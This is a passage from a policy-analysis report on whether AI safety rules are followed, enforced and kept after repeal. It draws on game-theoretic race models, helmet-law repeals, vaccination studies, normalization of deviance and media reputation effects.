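Employers in New York City have much of their discretion in deciding whether the law applies to them. Larger fines would do little about employers that can plausibly say it does not, so the city first needs a clearer definition of the tools the law covers and inspectors who can see how employers use them. California avoids most of this problem because its law uses computing power and revenue to determine which companies it covers, but developers there have discretion over what they promise.

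A minimum standard for frameworks would narrow that discretion. Gallagher proposes a system like financial accounting, in which an independent body writes the standards and a public regulator oversees it. Gallagher also reports Dean Ball's argument that the flexibility of SB 53 is a strength, because AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to specify the best precautions. An expert body would partly answer this objection because it could update its standards faster than a legislature could, but it would still need to know which precautions work.

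California also has limited means of detecting violations. SB 53 does not include third-party audits, although SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, did, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The quarterly summaries of internal risk are confidential. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check them, but argues that developers have little incentive to mislead, because written claims create a record that regulators can use if the claims later prove false. That deterrent depends on the truth coming out, perhaps through an employee or an accident.

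Outside checks are feasible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment in 2026. But SB 53 did not require this, and a company with something to hide could refuse. The attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and technical investigators, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). These hires could improve detection if they get access to more than published documents.

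The penalty alone might not deter a large developer, even one certain to be caught. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion. At that rate, the company earned $1 million in about 26 minutes. A precaution that delayed a major release by a week could easily cost more than the maximum penalty for one violation. The total sanction could be much larger, though, because the attorney general might count several violations in one case and a public finding could drive away customers. By comparison, the European cap for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million.

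There appears to be no published count of how many developers comply with SB 53, and no public record of a penalty under it. The law covers only five to eight large developers, so researchers could easily check whether each has published the required documents. Checking whether the companies follow their frameworks would be much harder, because it requires access to test results, security systems and decisions that they do not publish.

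## What happens when a requirement is abolished

Governments have withdrawn or postponed several AI requirements, in two cases before any company had to comply. Whether companies keep a safety measure once the law no longer requires it depends on why they adopted it and whether the law changed those reasons.

### Three possible results

After a repeal, adoption can return to its pre-law level, stay above it, or fall below it. Variants of the earlier audit example, in which an audit costs 2, can produce each outcome.

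- Adoption returns to its earlier level if the law only added a penalty. Suppose an audit lets a company market itself as careful, which gains it 3(1 − x) when a share x of companies have one. Adoption settles at one third without a law, rises to 100% under a strict mandate and drifts back to one third after repeal.
- Adoption stays up if the measure has become the norm. When customers shun unaudited companies more as audits become common, the tipping point is one half. A mandate that lifts an industry from near zero to above one half can then lapse without any loss of adoption.
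- Adoption falls lower if the mandate displaced voluntary motives, which economists call crowding out. Once the law makes every company buy an audit, having one no longer marks a company out as careful. If customers remain less impressed after the repeal, so that the marketing gain is a fifth smaller, adoption settles at one sixth instead of one third.

After a requirement is abolished, researchers need a count of adoption from before it began to tell whether adoption has returned to its earlier level or fallen below it. They have no such count for the White House commitments, for example.

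### The tipping point after repeal

In the race model, the outcome depends on the share of companies that are safe when the penalty is repealed. Suppose an unsafe company is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and has an 80% risk of losing everything in an accident. If the share of safe companies is above a tipping point of 43%, they earn more than unsafe ones and more companies become safe even without the law. If it is below 43%, companies abandon safety until none are safe. At an accident risk of 50% there is no tipping point, so companies abandon safety even if nearly all of them had complied, although they would be better off if they all stayed safe.

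These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real AI companies. Whether safety survives repeal depends on how many companies actually take precautions. If 90% publish a safety policy under the law but only 40% follow it, companies stop taking precautions after repeal even at the 80% risk. A small industry also needs a larger share of safe companies, because a company cannot race against itself. If six companies race each other in pairs at that risk, three safe companies earn less on average than the three unsafe ones, so safety survives only if at least four companies are safe.

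The replicator equation implies that the decline starts slowly. With a 50% accident risk and 95% of companies safe at repeal, adoption at first falls by 2.4 percentage points per unit of time, because there are few unsafe companies to copy. When adoption reaches 50%, it is falling by 16 points per unit of time. A survey soon after the repeal could find almost no change even if adoption is about to collapse. Real companies may react faster, since they can respond to news of the repeal without waiting to see an unsafe rival prosper.

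### Why restoring compliance can take a larger incentive

If a government regrets a repeal, restoring compliance may be expensive even if there is no tipping point. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (Polyak and Zdyrski, 2026) shows why with a model of the American pharmaceutical industry. In the model, drug companies comply or cut corners, regulators inspect or stay passive, and members of the public scrutinise companies or ignore them. Complying costs money and involves red tape. Regulators that inspect subsidise companies that comply and fine those that do not, and an attentive public also punishes offenders.

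Polyak and Zdyrski varied the subsidy and ran the model from two starting points, one with 95% of companies complying and one with 5%. Compliance collapsed in both cases when the subsidy was below 0.30. For compliance to exceed 90% after 150 time units, the subsidy had to be 0.325 when 95% of companies complied at the start and 0.35 when 5% did.

The difference arises because compliance spreads slowly by imitation when it starts near zero. If the advantage of complying is constant, the odds of compliance, x/(1 − x), grow by a constant percentage per unit of time. With an advantage of 0.1, compliance takes about 22 time units to reach 90% from a start of 50%, 51 from a start of 5%, and 91 from a start of 0.1%. Doubling the advantage halves each of these times. A government that wants 90% compliance by a fixed date therefore needs a larger incentive if compliance starts lower. A smaller incentive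 would still reach 90% eventually, whereas in an industry below a tipping point, too small an incentive would never reach it.

The gap between 0.325 and 0.35 is small, and it applies to a very long period, since one time unit is about a year. The gap would probably be wider over a period as short as a government's term.

In the model, weakening incentives changes compliance much more than strengthening them does. Cutting the fine by 20%, a kind of partial repeal, reduces average long-run compliance from 87% to almost zero, while most favourable changes of the same size add only three to five percentage points. This asymmetry depends on the fitted constants, which put the industry just below the amount of red tape at which compliance collapses. The constants are uncertain, because Polyak and Zdyrski fitted eight of them to only eight years of data, and four ended up at limits set in advance.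 Inspectors in the model also withdraw when nearly everyone complies, as in the enforcement cycle among AI regulators, so compliance can fall without any repeal.

### Lateness after a fine

A penalty can also change people's motives in ways that outlast it. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. After a four-week count of late arrivals, six randomly selected centres began to charge parents 10 shekels (then about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The centres cancelled the fine without explanation at the start of week 17.

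| Late parents per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness doubled under the fine and did not fall in the four weeks after it was abolished, so they were less punctual than before the fine was introduced.

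Gneezy and Rustichini could not decide between several explanations. Parents may at first have feared an unspecified consequence, such as losing the child's place, and then concluded from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Or they may have felt they should not take advantage of the teachers' patience, until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Lateness may also have encouraged more lateness, because one more late parent hardly adds to a teacher's burden when several others are late.

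The explanation based on information carries over to companies most easily. A developer may be cautious because it does not know how a government would react to a reckless release. A law like California's, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, puts a low figure on part of that risk, and the company would remember the figure after a repeal. Guilt is a less plausible motive for a company, though it may influence its employees.

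The fine was small compared with the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking, and Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. Parents also knew that the centre would notice every delay, whereas AI companies can hide many breaches. The four weeks of observation after the fine was removed were too short to show whether parents would eventually have returned to their old habits.

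### Attitudes to compulsory vaccination

Compulsion might also weaken the voluntary motives of people who would have complied anyway. Schmelz and Bowles (2021), in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, asked 2,653 Germans in spring and autumn 2020 whether they would agree to a COVID-19 vaccination. In both surveys, about two thirds supported getting a voluntary one, but the share who fully agreed to a compulsory one fell from 44% to 28%, even though daily infections had risen fifteenfold.

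Schmelz and Bowles (2022), in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, added a third survey in May 2021 and compared the answers of the 2,018 people who took part in all three. Only 3.3% opposed voluntary vaccination every time, while 16.5% opposed compulsory vaccination every time. Three quarters of those who always opposed compulsory vaccination were willing to be vaccinated voluntarily in at least one survey.

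In May 2021, 12% of these respondents opposed voluntary vaccination and 32% opposed compulsory vaccination, so a mandate could still have put many people off. By late July, about 73% of German adults had received at least one dose, roughly the share who had been willing or fully vaccinated in May. If the remaining adults thought as the opposed and undecided had in May, a mandate then would have had little net effect on willingness, because nearly as many undecided people would have turned in favour as against. Crowding out is therefore a greater danger when many people would still adopt voluntarily.

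Schmelz and Bowles also argue that people who choose to get vaccinated show others that they trust the vaccine, while compulsory vaccination is a much weaker sign of trust. High adoption under a mandate may therefore create a weaker norm than the same level of voluntary adoption, which matters if the mandate is repealed. If companies buy audits only because the law requires them, their rivals learn little about whether audits are worth the money.

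The surveys recorded attitudes to a hypothetical mandate, so they cannot show how people behave under a real one, let alone after its repeal. Resentment of control would affect a company mainly through its managers and staff. For instance, a safety team that once looked for unexpected risks might instead work on the documents a law requires, and the company might not resume the search for risks after the law is repealed.

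### Motorcycle helmets

Repeals of American motorcycle helmet laws provide much better measurements, because observers counted helmets on the road before and after. *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal In Arkansas and Texas* (Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer, 2000) and *Evaluation of the Repeal of Motorcycle Helmet Laws in Kentucky and Louisiana* (Ulmer and Preusser, 2003) cover four states that stopped requiring helmets for most adults.

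| State and year of repeal | Helmet use under the law | Helmet use after repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, 1997 | 97% | 52% in 1998 |
| Texas, 1997 | 97% | 66% in 1998 |
| Kentucky, 1998 | 96% | 65% in 1999, 56% in 2001 |
| Louisiana, 1999 | 100% | 52% in 2000 and 2001 |

Most of the fall came within four months. Among injured riders in Texas, 91% wore helmets in the eight months before the repeal, 69% in the four months after it and about 57% the following year. A 1991 government review cited by Preusser and colleagues found that laws covering all riders roughly double helmet use. That implies about half of riders would wear one without such a law, so helmet use appears to have returned to that level after the repeals.

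Florida's figures suggest that this level is fairly stable. The state repealed its law in 2000, and helmet use was 47% in 2002 and 54% in 2010, according to *Motorcycle Helmet Use and Crash Trends 10 Years After Florida's Helmet Law*. A repeal also doesn't seem to prevent later compliance if the law returns. Louisiana first repealed its law in 1976 and reintroduced it in 1982, yet observers found full compliance in 1998.

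Reinstating a law may not return safety to its earlier level. Louisiana reinstated its motorcycle helmet law again in 2004, but its rate of motorcycle deaths did not return to the level before the 1999 repeal, according to *Motorcycle helmet effectiveness in reducing head, face and brain injuries*. Death rates also depend on other things besides helmet use, including how far people ride.

All four states still required young riders to wear helmets. But in Texas, helmet use fell among injured young riders too, perhaps because police could no longer tell just by looking whether a rider without a helmet was breaking the law. Partially repealing an AI rule could similarly reduce compliance among the companies it still covered, if inspectors first had to establish which companies those were.

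Helmet counts can also overstate compliance. Nearly all riders observed in Florida in 1998, when the law was still in force, wore a helmet, but only 65% wore one that met the federal standard, according to *Florida's Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal*, a summary by NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. *Evaluation of the Repeal of the All-Rider Motorcycle Helmet Law in Florida* (Ulmer and Northrup, 2005) puts the figure at 59%. Comparing total helmet use before and after the repeal would therefore misjudge how much protection riders lost.

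The states' own decisions may be a closer parallel to those of companies, because legislatures are organisations that can watch one another. No state required helmets before 1966. Congress then made some highway funds conditional on a universal helmet law, and 47 states had one by 1975. Congress dropped the condition that year, and only 19 states still had a universal law by 1980, with 20 at the end of 2001. Most of the gain disappeared, but a large minority of states kept the requirement. The condition applied to every state, so there is no comparison group to show how many would have passed laws without it.

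AI companies seem likely to abandon burdensome safety measures at least as readily as riders abandoned helmets. A rider who stops wearing a helmet bears much of the extra risk and gains no lead over other riders, whereas an AI developer that drops a precaution can pass much of the risk to outsiders and may overtake a rival. Measures that delay releases would be the most likely to disappear after a repeal, because skipping tests saves time on every new model, while a developer that has already built a secure system for its model weights may save little by dismantling it.

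Direct evidence about companies is scarcer. Polyak and Zdyrski show that American drug inspections dropped sharply in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic restricted travel and access to factories. Recalls stayed between about 1,050 and 1,300 a year from 2020 to 2023. Companies may have maintained their standards, or fewer inspections may have left more faults undiscovered. The legal requirements also remained in force, so companies could expect inspectors to return.

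### The American reporting order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They had to describe the training, their protection of the model's weights and the results of red-team tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

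Some developers had probably complied by then. In January 2024, the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report. But the Commerce Department never completed the rule it proposed in September 2024, which would have required quarterly reports. The reports were confidential, and there appears to be no public count of the companies that sent them. Wang and colleagues' check of the White House commitments cannot provide one, because a company could have reported without leaving any public evidence.

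It is also unclear whether companies stopped sending this information after the revocation. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed voluntary testing agreements with the government's AI Safety Institute in August 2024, and both continued to work with it after the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some exchange with the government therefore survived, but it had begun voluntarily and did not cover every developer subject to the order.

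Developers' public conduct gives no clear answer either. The number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but several developers weakened their promises to pause. The order had required neither frameworks nor pauses, though revoking it may still have affected both indirectly by showing companies which way policy was moving. Anthropic, for instance, cited American politics' shift towards competitiveness when it dropped its promise to pause.

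Developers below the computing threshold or outside the United States make an imperfect comparison group, because the companies below the threshold were mostly smaller and foreign developers faced different governments and markets. Other rules also soon affected many of the same companies. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold, took effect in January 2026. Researchers therefore had less than a year to observe large American developers between the end of the federal order and the start of the state law, and the information they needed was secret.

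### Rules that changed before they applied

Colorado passed a law in May 2024 on AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. It would have required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Most businesses using these systems would also have had to run a risk management programme, assess their impact every year and notify the people affected. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026.

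No company ever had to comply with the original law, so the case cannot show whether compliance survives abolition. It could show whether companies prepare for a mandate and then stop, but no one appears to have counted how many companies prepared during those two years or recorded what they kept after May 2026. Employers and lenders in states without such a law could serve as a comparison group, though an imperfect one, because a company that changed its software for Colorado might have used the new version everywhere. Companies may also have kept some preparations because they expected them to be useful under the replacement.

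The European Union kept its requirements but gave companies more time. Under the AI Act, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and show that a system meets the Act's standards before selling it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI built into products already covered by other safety rules. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

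Companies could anticipate the delay from November 2025, when the European Commission proposed it. Some may already have done most of the work by then, and others may have stopped preparing, but there appears to be no survey that compares the same companies before and after the proposal. Researchers could instead compare companies that faced different deadlines. When the Commission made its proposal, providers of stand-alone systems had less than nine months left, while makers of regulated products had more than 20. If the proposal interrupted preparations, the effect should have been greater among providers of stand-alone systems. Researchers would have to allow for other differences between the two groups, such as the long experience that makers of medical devices or machinery have of proving that their products are safe.

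A delay can also weaken compliance with the new deadline. A company that prepared on time paid for work that its rivals could put off for another 16 months. If missing a deadline that holds would cost three times as much as preparing for it, preparing is worthwhile only when the company thinks the deadline has more than a one-in-three chance of holding. Each postponement gives companies a reason to lower that estimate, even if the requirements and penalties stay the same.

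## How a change in perceived risk moves adoption

Adoption can fall even if the law stays the same, because companies also respond to perceived risk. Perceived risk is how likely decision-makers think harm is, and it can change while the true probability does not. Researchers have modelled and tested its effect on adoption most fully for childhood vaccination, which has long records of both vaccinations and infections.

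### The voluntary level of vaccination

*Vaccination and the theory of games* (Bauch and Earn, 2004) models parents who weigh the risk of a vaccine against the risk of a disease. In the model, the vaccine always prevents the disease but may harm the child.

Let r be the harm that parents expect from the vaccine divided by the harm they expect from an infection. If r is 0.1, vaccinating is worthwhile to them only if an unvaccinated child has more than a 10% chance of infection.

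That chance depends on what other parents do. If they vaccinate a share P of children, a standard epidemic model puts it at 1 − 1/(R0(1 − P)), where R0 is the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. Parents have no reason to change their choices when the chance equals r. Solving for P gives the equilibrium, in the notation of Tjikundi and Broom (2025), in *The Vaccination Game on Networks*:

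P* = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − r))

For a disease with an R0 of 10, the formula gives the following levels of coverage.

| Perceived relative risk of the vaccine (r) | Share of children vaccinated |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0% |

As r rises, coverage falls slowly at first and then steeply. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers coverage by nine percentage points, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers coverage by fifty.

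Bauch and Earn concluded that scares tend to cause larger declines in uptake for more contagious diseases. In the formula, this holds for a scare bad enough to end vaccination altogether, because coverage starts higher for a more contagious disease. A milder scare causes a smaller decline for a more contagious disease. If r rises from 0.1 to 0.5, coverage falls by 18 percentage points when R0 is 5 and by 9 when R0 is 10.

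The formula also treats everyone as equally exposed. Tjikundi and Broom replaced this assumption with records of real contacts, including those among 86 people in a Malawian village. Coverage in the village was higher than in an equivalent evenly mixed population when r was below about 0.39, and lower when r was above it. The same change in belief can therefore change adoption more where people's contacts differ widely.

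### Why success lowers uptake

A disease with an R0 of 10 dies out once 90% of children are immune. An unvaccinated child then faces no danger, so even a tiny perceived risk from the vaccine is a reason to skip it. Some parents therefore rely on the immunity of other people's children, and voluntary coverage settles just below the level that would eliminate the disease.

*Statistical physics of vaccination* (Wang, Bauch and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated disease similar to measles. Parents decide whether to vaccinate their children in response to recent infections, which they remember for about four months. Vaccine uptake reaches 96% when infections are common, above the 93% needed for elimination, but drops as infections become rare. Average uptake stays below 80%, and epidemics return about every 12 years. Western countries have kept polio and diphtheria vaccination above the elimination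 threshold for decades, but the paper notes that these vaccinations were essentially mandatory.

Free-riding can start soon after a vaccine becomes available. Bauch, Bhattacharyya and Ball (2010), in *Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs*, simulated a new programme in which earlier parents' choices affected the level of infection each year's parents faced. The first parents vaccinated at very high rates because the disease was still common, but coverage dropped significantly within two to five years. It then stayed fairly high if the disease was dangerous, but swung widely from year to year if it was mild. A less effective vaccine sometimes had higher uptake because the disease kept spreading, so parents still saw a reason to vaccinate.

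An AI safety measure could face the same difficulty. If testing prevents accidents, companies see few of them and may conclude that they need less testing. A mandate avoids this problem to the extent that inspectors keep enforcing it when violations and accidents are rare.

### Two British vaccine scares

*Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold* (Bauch and Bhattacharyya, 2012) tested such a model on two scares in England and Wales. Media reports of alleged harm from the whooping cough vaccine began in 1974, and reports linking the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism began in 1998. The data were yearly figures for vaccine coverage and infections, from 1971 to 1988 for whooping cough and from 1995 to 2009 for measles.

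In both scares, coverage took four to five years to reach its lowest point, even though the alarming reports had spread through national newspapers, television and radio at the start. Bauch and Bhattacharyya suspected that parents were also learning from one another. They therefore used the replicator equation, with parents in place of companies:

dx/dt = κ × x(1 − x) × (L − ω)

Here x is the share of parents who vaccinate, κ sets the speed of learning, L is the current number of infections and ω is the perceived risk of the vaccine relative to that of the disease. When ω jumps, coverage starts to fall. The fall eventually raises infections, and coverage recovers once L exceeds ω.

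The researchers compared this model with versions that left out social learning, the response to infections, or both. They combined each of the four versions with five possible paths for perceived vaccine risk, such as a sudden jump followed by a steady decline, to get 20 candidates. They scored each candidate on how well it fitted the coverage data, with a penalty for each adjustable number.

The full model did better than most of the alternatives. For MMR, the full model, which also simulated the spread of measles, scored best of the 20 candidates when combined with one of the simplest paths. Social learning delayed the low point in coverage, matching the data, and the response to infections reproduced small rises and falls during the recovery. Without social learning, simulated coverage reacted too quickly to each change in infections.

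The model could sometimes make forecasts too. Using whooping cough data only up to 1978, when a large outbreak occurred, it predicted vaccine coverage and infections fairly well for the next ten years, but its forecasts were poor when the data ended in 1977. For MMR, it forecast well only from 2005, when coverage was already clearly recovering.

The model's main weakness is that it used no measurements of what parents believed. Bauch and Bhattacharyya chose paths for perceived risk over time and adjusted them to fit the coverage data. They therefore inferred from behaviour that perceived vaccine risk rose 27-fold in the whooping cough scare and fourfold in the MMR scare. The most flexible path, which had five adjustable numbers and included no social learning or response to infections, beat the full model in three of four comparisons. A stricter test would take the path of beliefs from surveys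 of parents.

### When a popular choice seems safer

In these models, coverage can always recover if beliefs do, however low it falls, because vaccinating is most attractive when few others do it and the disease is therefore common. Bauch and Earn nevertheless expected coverage to be relatively difficult to restore after a scare, even if perceived risk fell greatly. Their equilibrium formula alone does not explain why, because coverage returns to 89% whenever r returns to 0.1.

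Low coverage may itself make parents distrust a vaccine. *Co-evolution of Vaccination Behavior and Perceived Vaccination Risk* (Liu and Wu, 2022) assumes that people regard a popular choice as safe. The vaccine therefore seems safer when many people vaccinate, which encourages more to do so, and riskier when few do, which discourages others.

In their main example, R0 is 3.5 and an infection costs 10. The perceived cost of the vaccine varies between 1 and 3, and it falls only while more than two thirds of people vaccinate. The formulas then give two stable outcomes:

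- People think the vaccine costs 1, and coverage settles at about 68%.
- People think the vaccine costs 3, and coverage settles at about 59%.

Two populations with the same vaccine and the same disease can therefore end up with different beliefs and different coverage. A temporary scare could move a population from high coverage to low coverage. Coverage would then stay low after the scare ended, because people would see many others refusing the vaccine.

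The gap of nine points is modest, and both outcomes are possible only if the disease is moderately contagious and unvaccinated people influence opinion more strongly than vaccinated people do. In the example, unvaccinated people have twice the influence. The formulas imply that the lower outcome would disappear if that ratio fell below 1.45, so a campaign that publicised the experience of vaccinated people might reverse the damage. Liu and Wu call this a toy model and did not fit it to data from a real scare.

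### What happens if AI companies become less worried

In the AI race model, a change in perceived risk could do more lasting damage to safety, because safety measures become less profitable as fewer companies adopt them. The illustrative calculation below replaces the true risk of an accident with the risk companies perceive, and assumes that companies copy whichever practice they expect to be most profitable. The studies of the race model did not test either assumption.

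In the earlier example, where unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the tipping point is 43% if companies believe the accident risk p_r is 80%. If 90% of companies are safe and a run of uneventful releases then convinces everyone that the risk is only 60%, there is no longer a tipping point, so companies begin to abandon safety.

Under the replicator equation, adoption at first falls by only about two percentage points per unit of time. It reaches 50% after 7.3 units and 40% after 8.3. If an alarming discovery restores the belief in an 80% risk when adoption is at 50%, adoption slowly rises back to 100%. If the same discovery comes one unit later, at 40% adoption, adoption keeps falling to zero.

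Higher perceived risk can make up for lower adoption, but only to a point. When a share x of companies is safe, safety spreads only if companies believe that the risk p_r is above 1 − x/(s(1 + x)), where s is the speed advantage of unsafe companies. At s = 1.5, the thresholds for p_r are as follows.

| Share of companies that are safe | Believed accident risk above which safety grows |
|---|---|
| 90% | 68% |
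| 50% | 78% |
| 40% | 81% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 10% | 94% |
| 1% | 99.3% |

When 90% of companies are safe, adoption can thus withstand a fall in perceived risk from 80% to 70%. But once adoption has dropped to 20%, returning perceived risk to 80% is not enough to restore it. When adoption is near zero, greater perceived risk alone cannot restart it unless companies think an accident is practically certain, because a lone safe company loses to every faster rival.

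This is the opposite of the vaccination equilibrium, where a lone vaccinated child benefits most because everyone around is unprotected. The difference comes from the assumption that a safe company gains nothing when its rival has an accident. If the prize went to the safe company instead, as in the variant described earlier, returning to the original belief would be enough to revive adoption, as long as a few companies stayed safe or adopted safety measures again.

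If the true risk stayed at 80%, mistaken confidence might not last long, because four in five companies that skipped precautions would lose everything and the others would presumably notice. Such confidence is more likely to persist when accidents are rare, delayed or easy to hide. Parents in the 1970s could respond to a visible outbreak of whooping cough, but AI developers may get no comparable warning before a catastrophe.

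### Where the comparison with vaccination fails

A vaccine protects the person who receives it, whereas an AI safety measure may mostly protect outsiders. A developer could be convinced that its model might help someone build a biological weapon and still expect to lose little itself. In the race model, only the company's own expected loss affects its choice, so greater concern about harm to the public could raise adoption only indirectly, if it led to new laws or made customers and employees leave.

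The vaccination models also assume so many parents that each one's choice hardly matters. There are only a few leading AI companies, so the gradual decline in the illustration could happen as a few sudden steps. But six companies could also agree to restore precautions together and so pass the tipping point at once, which millions of parents could hardly do.

AI also changes faster than measles does. R0 and severity are roughly constant in the disease models, while each new AI model may be more capable, better protected, or both. A fall in perceived risk from 80% to 60% could therefore be a mistake or a correct response to better safeguards. Even if the lower estimate were correct for current AI models, companies might wrongly apply it to the next generation.

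Weighing risks is only one reason people refuse a vaccine. Ntais and Talias (2026), in *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, reviewed 48 sources and concluded that game theory is less useful when people go unvaccinated mainly because of mistrust, misinformation or poor access. They also found that vaccination resembles different games depending on social norms, the vaccine and the disease. An AI company might likewise skip a safety measure because it lacks qualified staff or doubts that the measure works. Alarm about the risk would then do little to change the company's decision unless it could also get help or better evidence.

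### Normalization of deviance

The illustration started with a run of uneventful releases that made companies less worried. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. In what she called the normalization of deviance, an organisation repeatedly departs from a safety standard without disaster, and its staff gradually come to regard the departure as normal.

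Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber O-rings that sealed joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a flight survived the erosion, it seemed more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the manufacturer warned the O-rings could fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. Earlier, the organisation had to show that a launch was safe, but by then people who wanted to delay one had to prove it was unsafe.

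*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to the same drift. It identifies four causes of this drift and finds all four in AI development.

- Production pressure: competition makes tests that could delay a release look like an obstacle.
- False assurance: staff treat a release without an incident as proof that both the model and its tests were adequate.
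- Structural secrecy: warnings from a safety team may not reach the people who decide on a release.
- Weak independent oversight: companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies.

Barkett and colleagues illustrate the last two causes with other disasters. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had handled minor faults with informal workarounds for years, so in 1979 they misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX for the aviation regulator. A system that could push the plane's nose down relied on a single sensor, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019.

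This account differs from the race model, in which companies knowingly trade safety for speed. The engineers and managers who authorised the Challenger launch believed that it was safe. The Boeing case is closer to the race model. Barkett and colleagues write that engineers there knew the risks and that the company overrode their concerns under commercial pressure. If an AI company drifted as NASA did, it could follow every step of its safety policy while the people applying the policy became used to worse results. Measures of adoption would not show the change, because the company would still run the same tests.

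The absence of disaster is some evidence of safety, although Barkett and colleagues call it logically invalid to treat it that way. Suppose a company thinks the risk of disaster from each release is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. After ten releases without a disaster, it should lower the probability of the 10% figure from 50% to about 28%. The mistake is to ignore near misses, which are evidence of danger, and to assume that a more capable model is as safe as earlier ones.

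The evidence for normalization in older industries is fairly broad. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of it in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. However, they chose their own three cases from thoroughly investigated disasters. Such cases can show how normalization works, but not how often it happens without leading to a disaster, or how often organisations notice and correct it.

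The evidence for AI companies is much weaker. It is mainly statements by safety researchers who resigned, companies' control over their own policies, and the gap between test results and safety in use. Barkett and colleagues do not measure how dangerous staff thought their models were before and after uneventful releases. They acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", and that the same facts could describe organisations learning under difficult conditions. AI companies also discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did, though awareness of a risk may not be enough to stop the drift.

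To counter false assurance, Barkett and colleagues propose requiring separate evidence of safety for each new generation of models, however well earlier releases went. They would give a team independent of those under pressure to release a model the authority to stop its release. They also suggest anonymous incident reports, like those in aviation, so that other companies can learn from near misses. In the race model's terms, these steps could keep perceived risk from falling merely because nothing has gone wrong yet.

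Barkett and colleagues also propose distinguishing normalization from learning by comparing successive versions of companies' safety policies. Revisions should follow new information about risks if companies are learning, but loosen rules after competitive events, such as a rival's release, if companies are normalizing deviance. Zhu found that 75% of traced changes to frontier safety frameworks weakened or removed a commitment. This fits normalization, but a count of changes does not show what prompted them. Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause included both inconclusive test results and a political shift towards competitiveness, so its revision fits either explanation.

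## How scandals work through reputation

A company can become less worried about accidents after a run of uneventful releases, until a scandal renews the worry. A scandal can also encourage a company to adopt safety measures without changing anyone's estimate of the risk, if customers, staff or investors punish it for unsafe conduct. The damage to its reputation then acts as a sanction, even without a law or pledge.

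### From an incident to a loss

Reputation gives a company a reason to adopt a safety measure only if several things happen in turn. An AI system must cause harm, somebody must report it, and people the company depends on must react in ways that reduce its sales, staff or market value. The company must then expect future such losses to exceed the cost of preventing them.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes et al., 2025) gives an example in which concern for reputation seems to have changed a company's behaviour. In 2019, the Guardian reported that Apple contractors were listening to recordings from the voice assistant Siri, some of them highly sensitive. After a public backlash, Apple apologised and let users choose whether to have their recordings reviewed. It is less clear whether Apple lost customers or only feared losing them.

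The chances of the steps multiply, so a low chance at any one step can remove a company's incentive to adopt a safety measure. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of an incident that a $3 million safety measure would prevent. If the press learns of half of such incidents, half of the reports provoke a reaction, and a reaction costs the company $200 million, the expected loss is $5 million and the measure is worth buying. If the press learns of only a quarter, the expected loss falls to $2.5 million, which is less than the measure costs.

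Each step can fail. Outsiders may never hear of an incident that happens inside a company. Users may not believe the report, or may have no better product to switch to. The victims may not be customers. And a company that fears bad publicity may find it easier to hide its conduct than to improve it.

### Creators, users and two kinds of media

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues model how a report leads to a loss. In each round, a user decides whether to adopt a creator's AI product, which the creator has made either safe or unsafe. Creators gain from every adoption, but safe products cost them more to make. Users gain from adopting a safe product and lose more than that from adopting an unsafe one.

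Users cannot see whether a product is safe. They can adopt every product, refuse every product, or follow a media outlet's advice. A careful outlet investigates creators and judges them correctly with probability q, but its advice costs users something. A careless outlet's advice is free, but its judgments are no better than chance.

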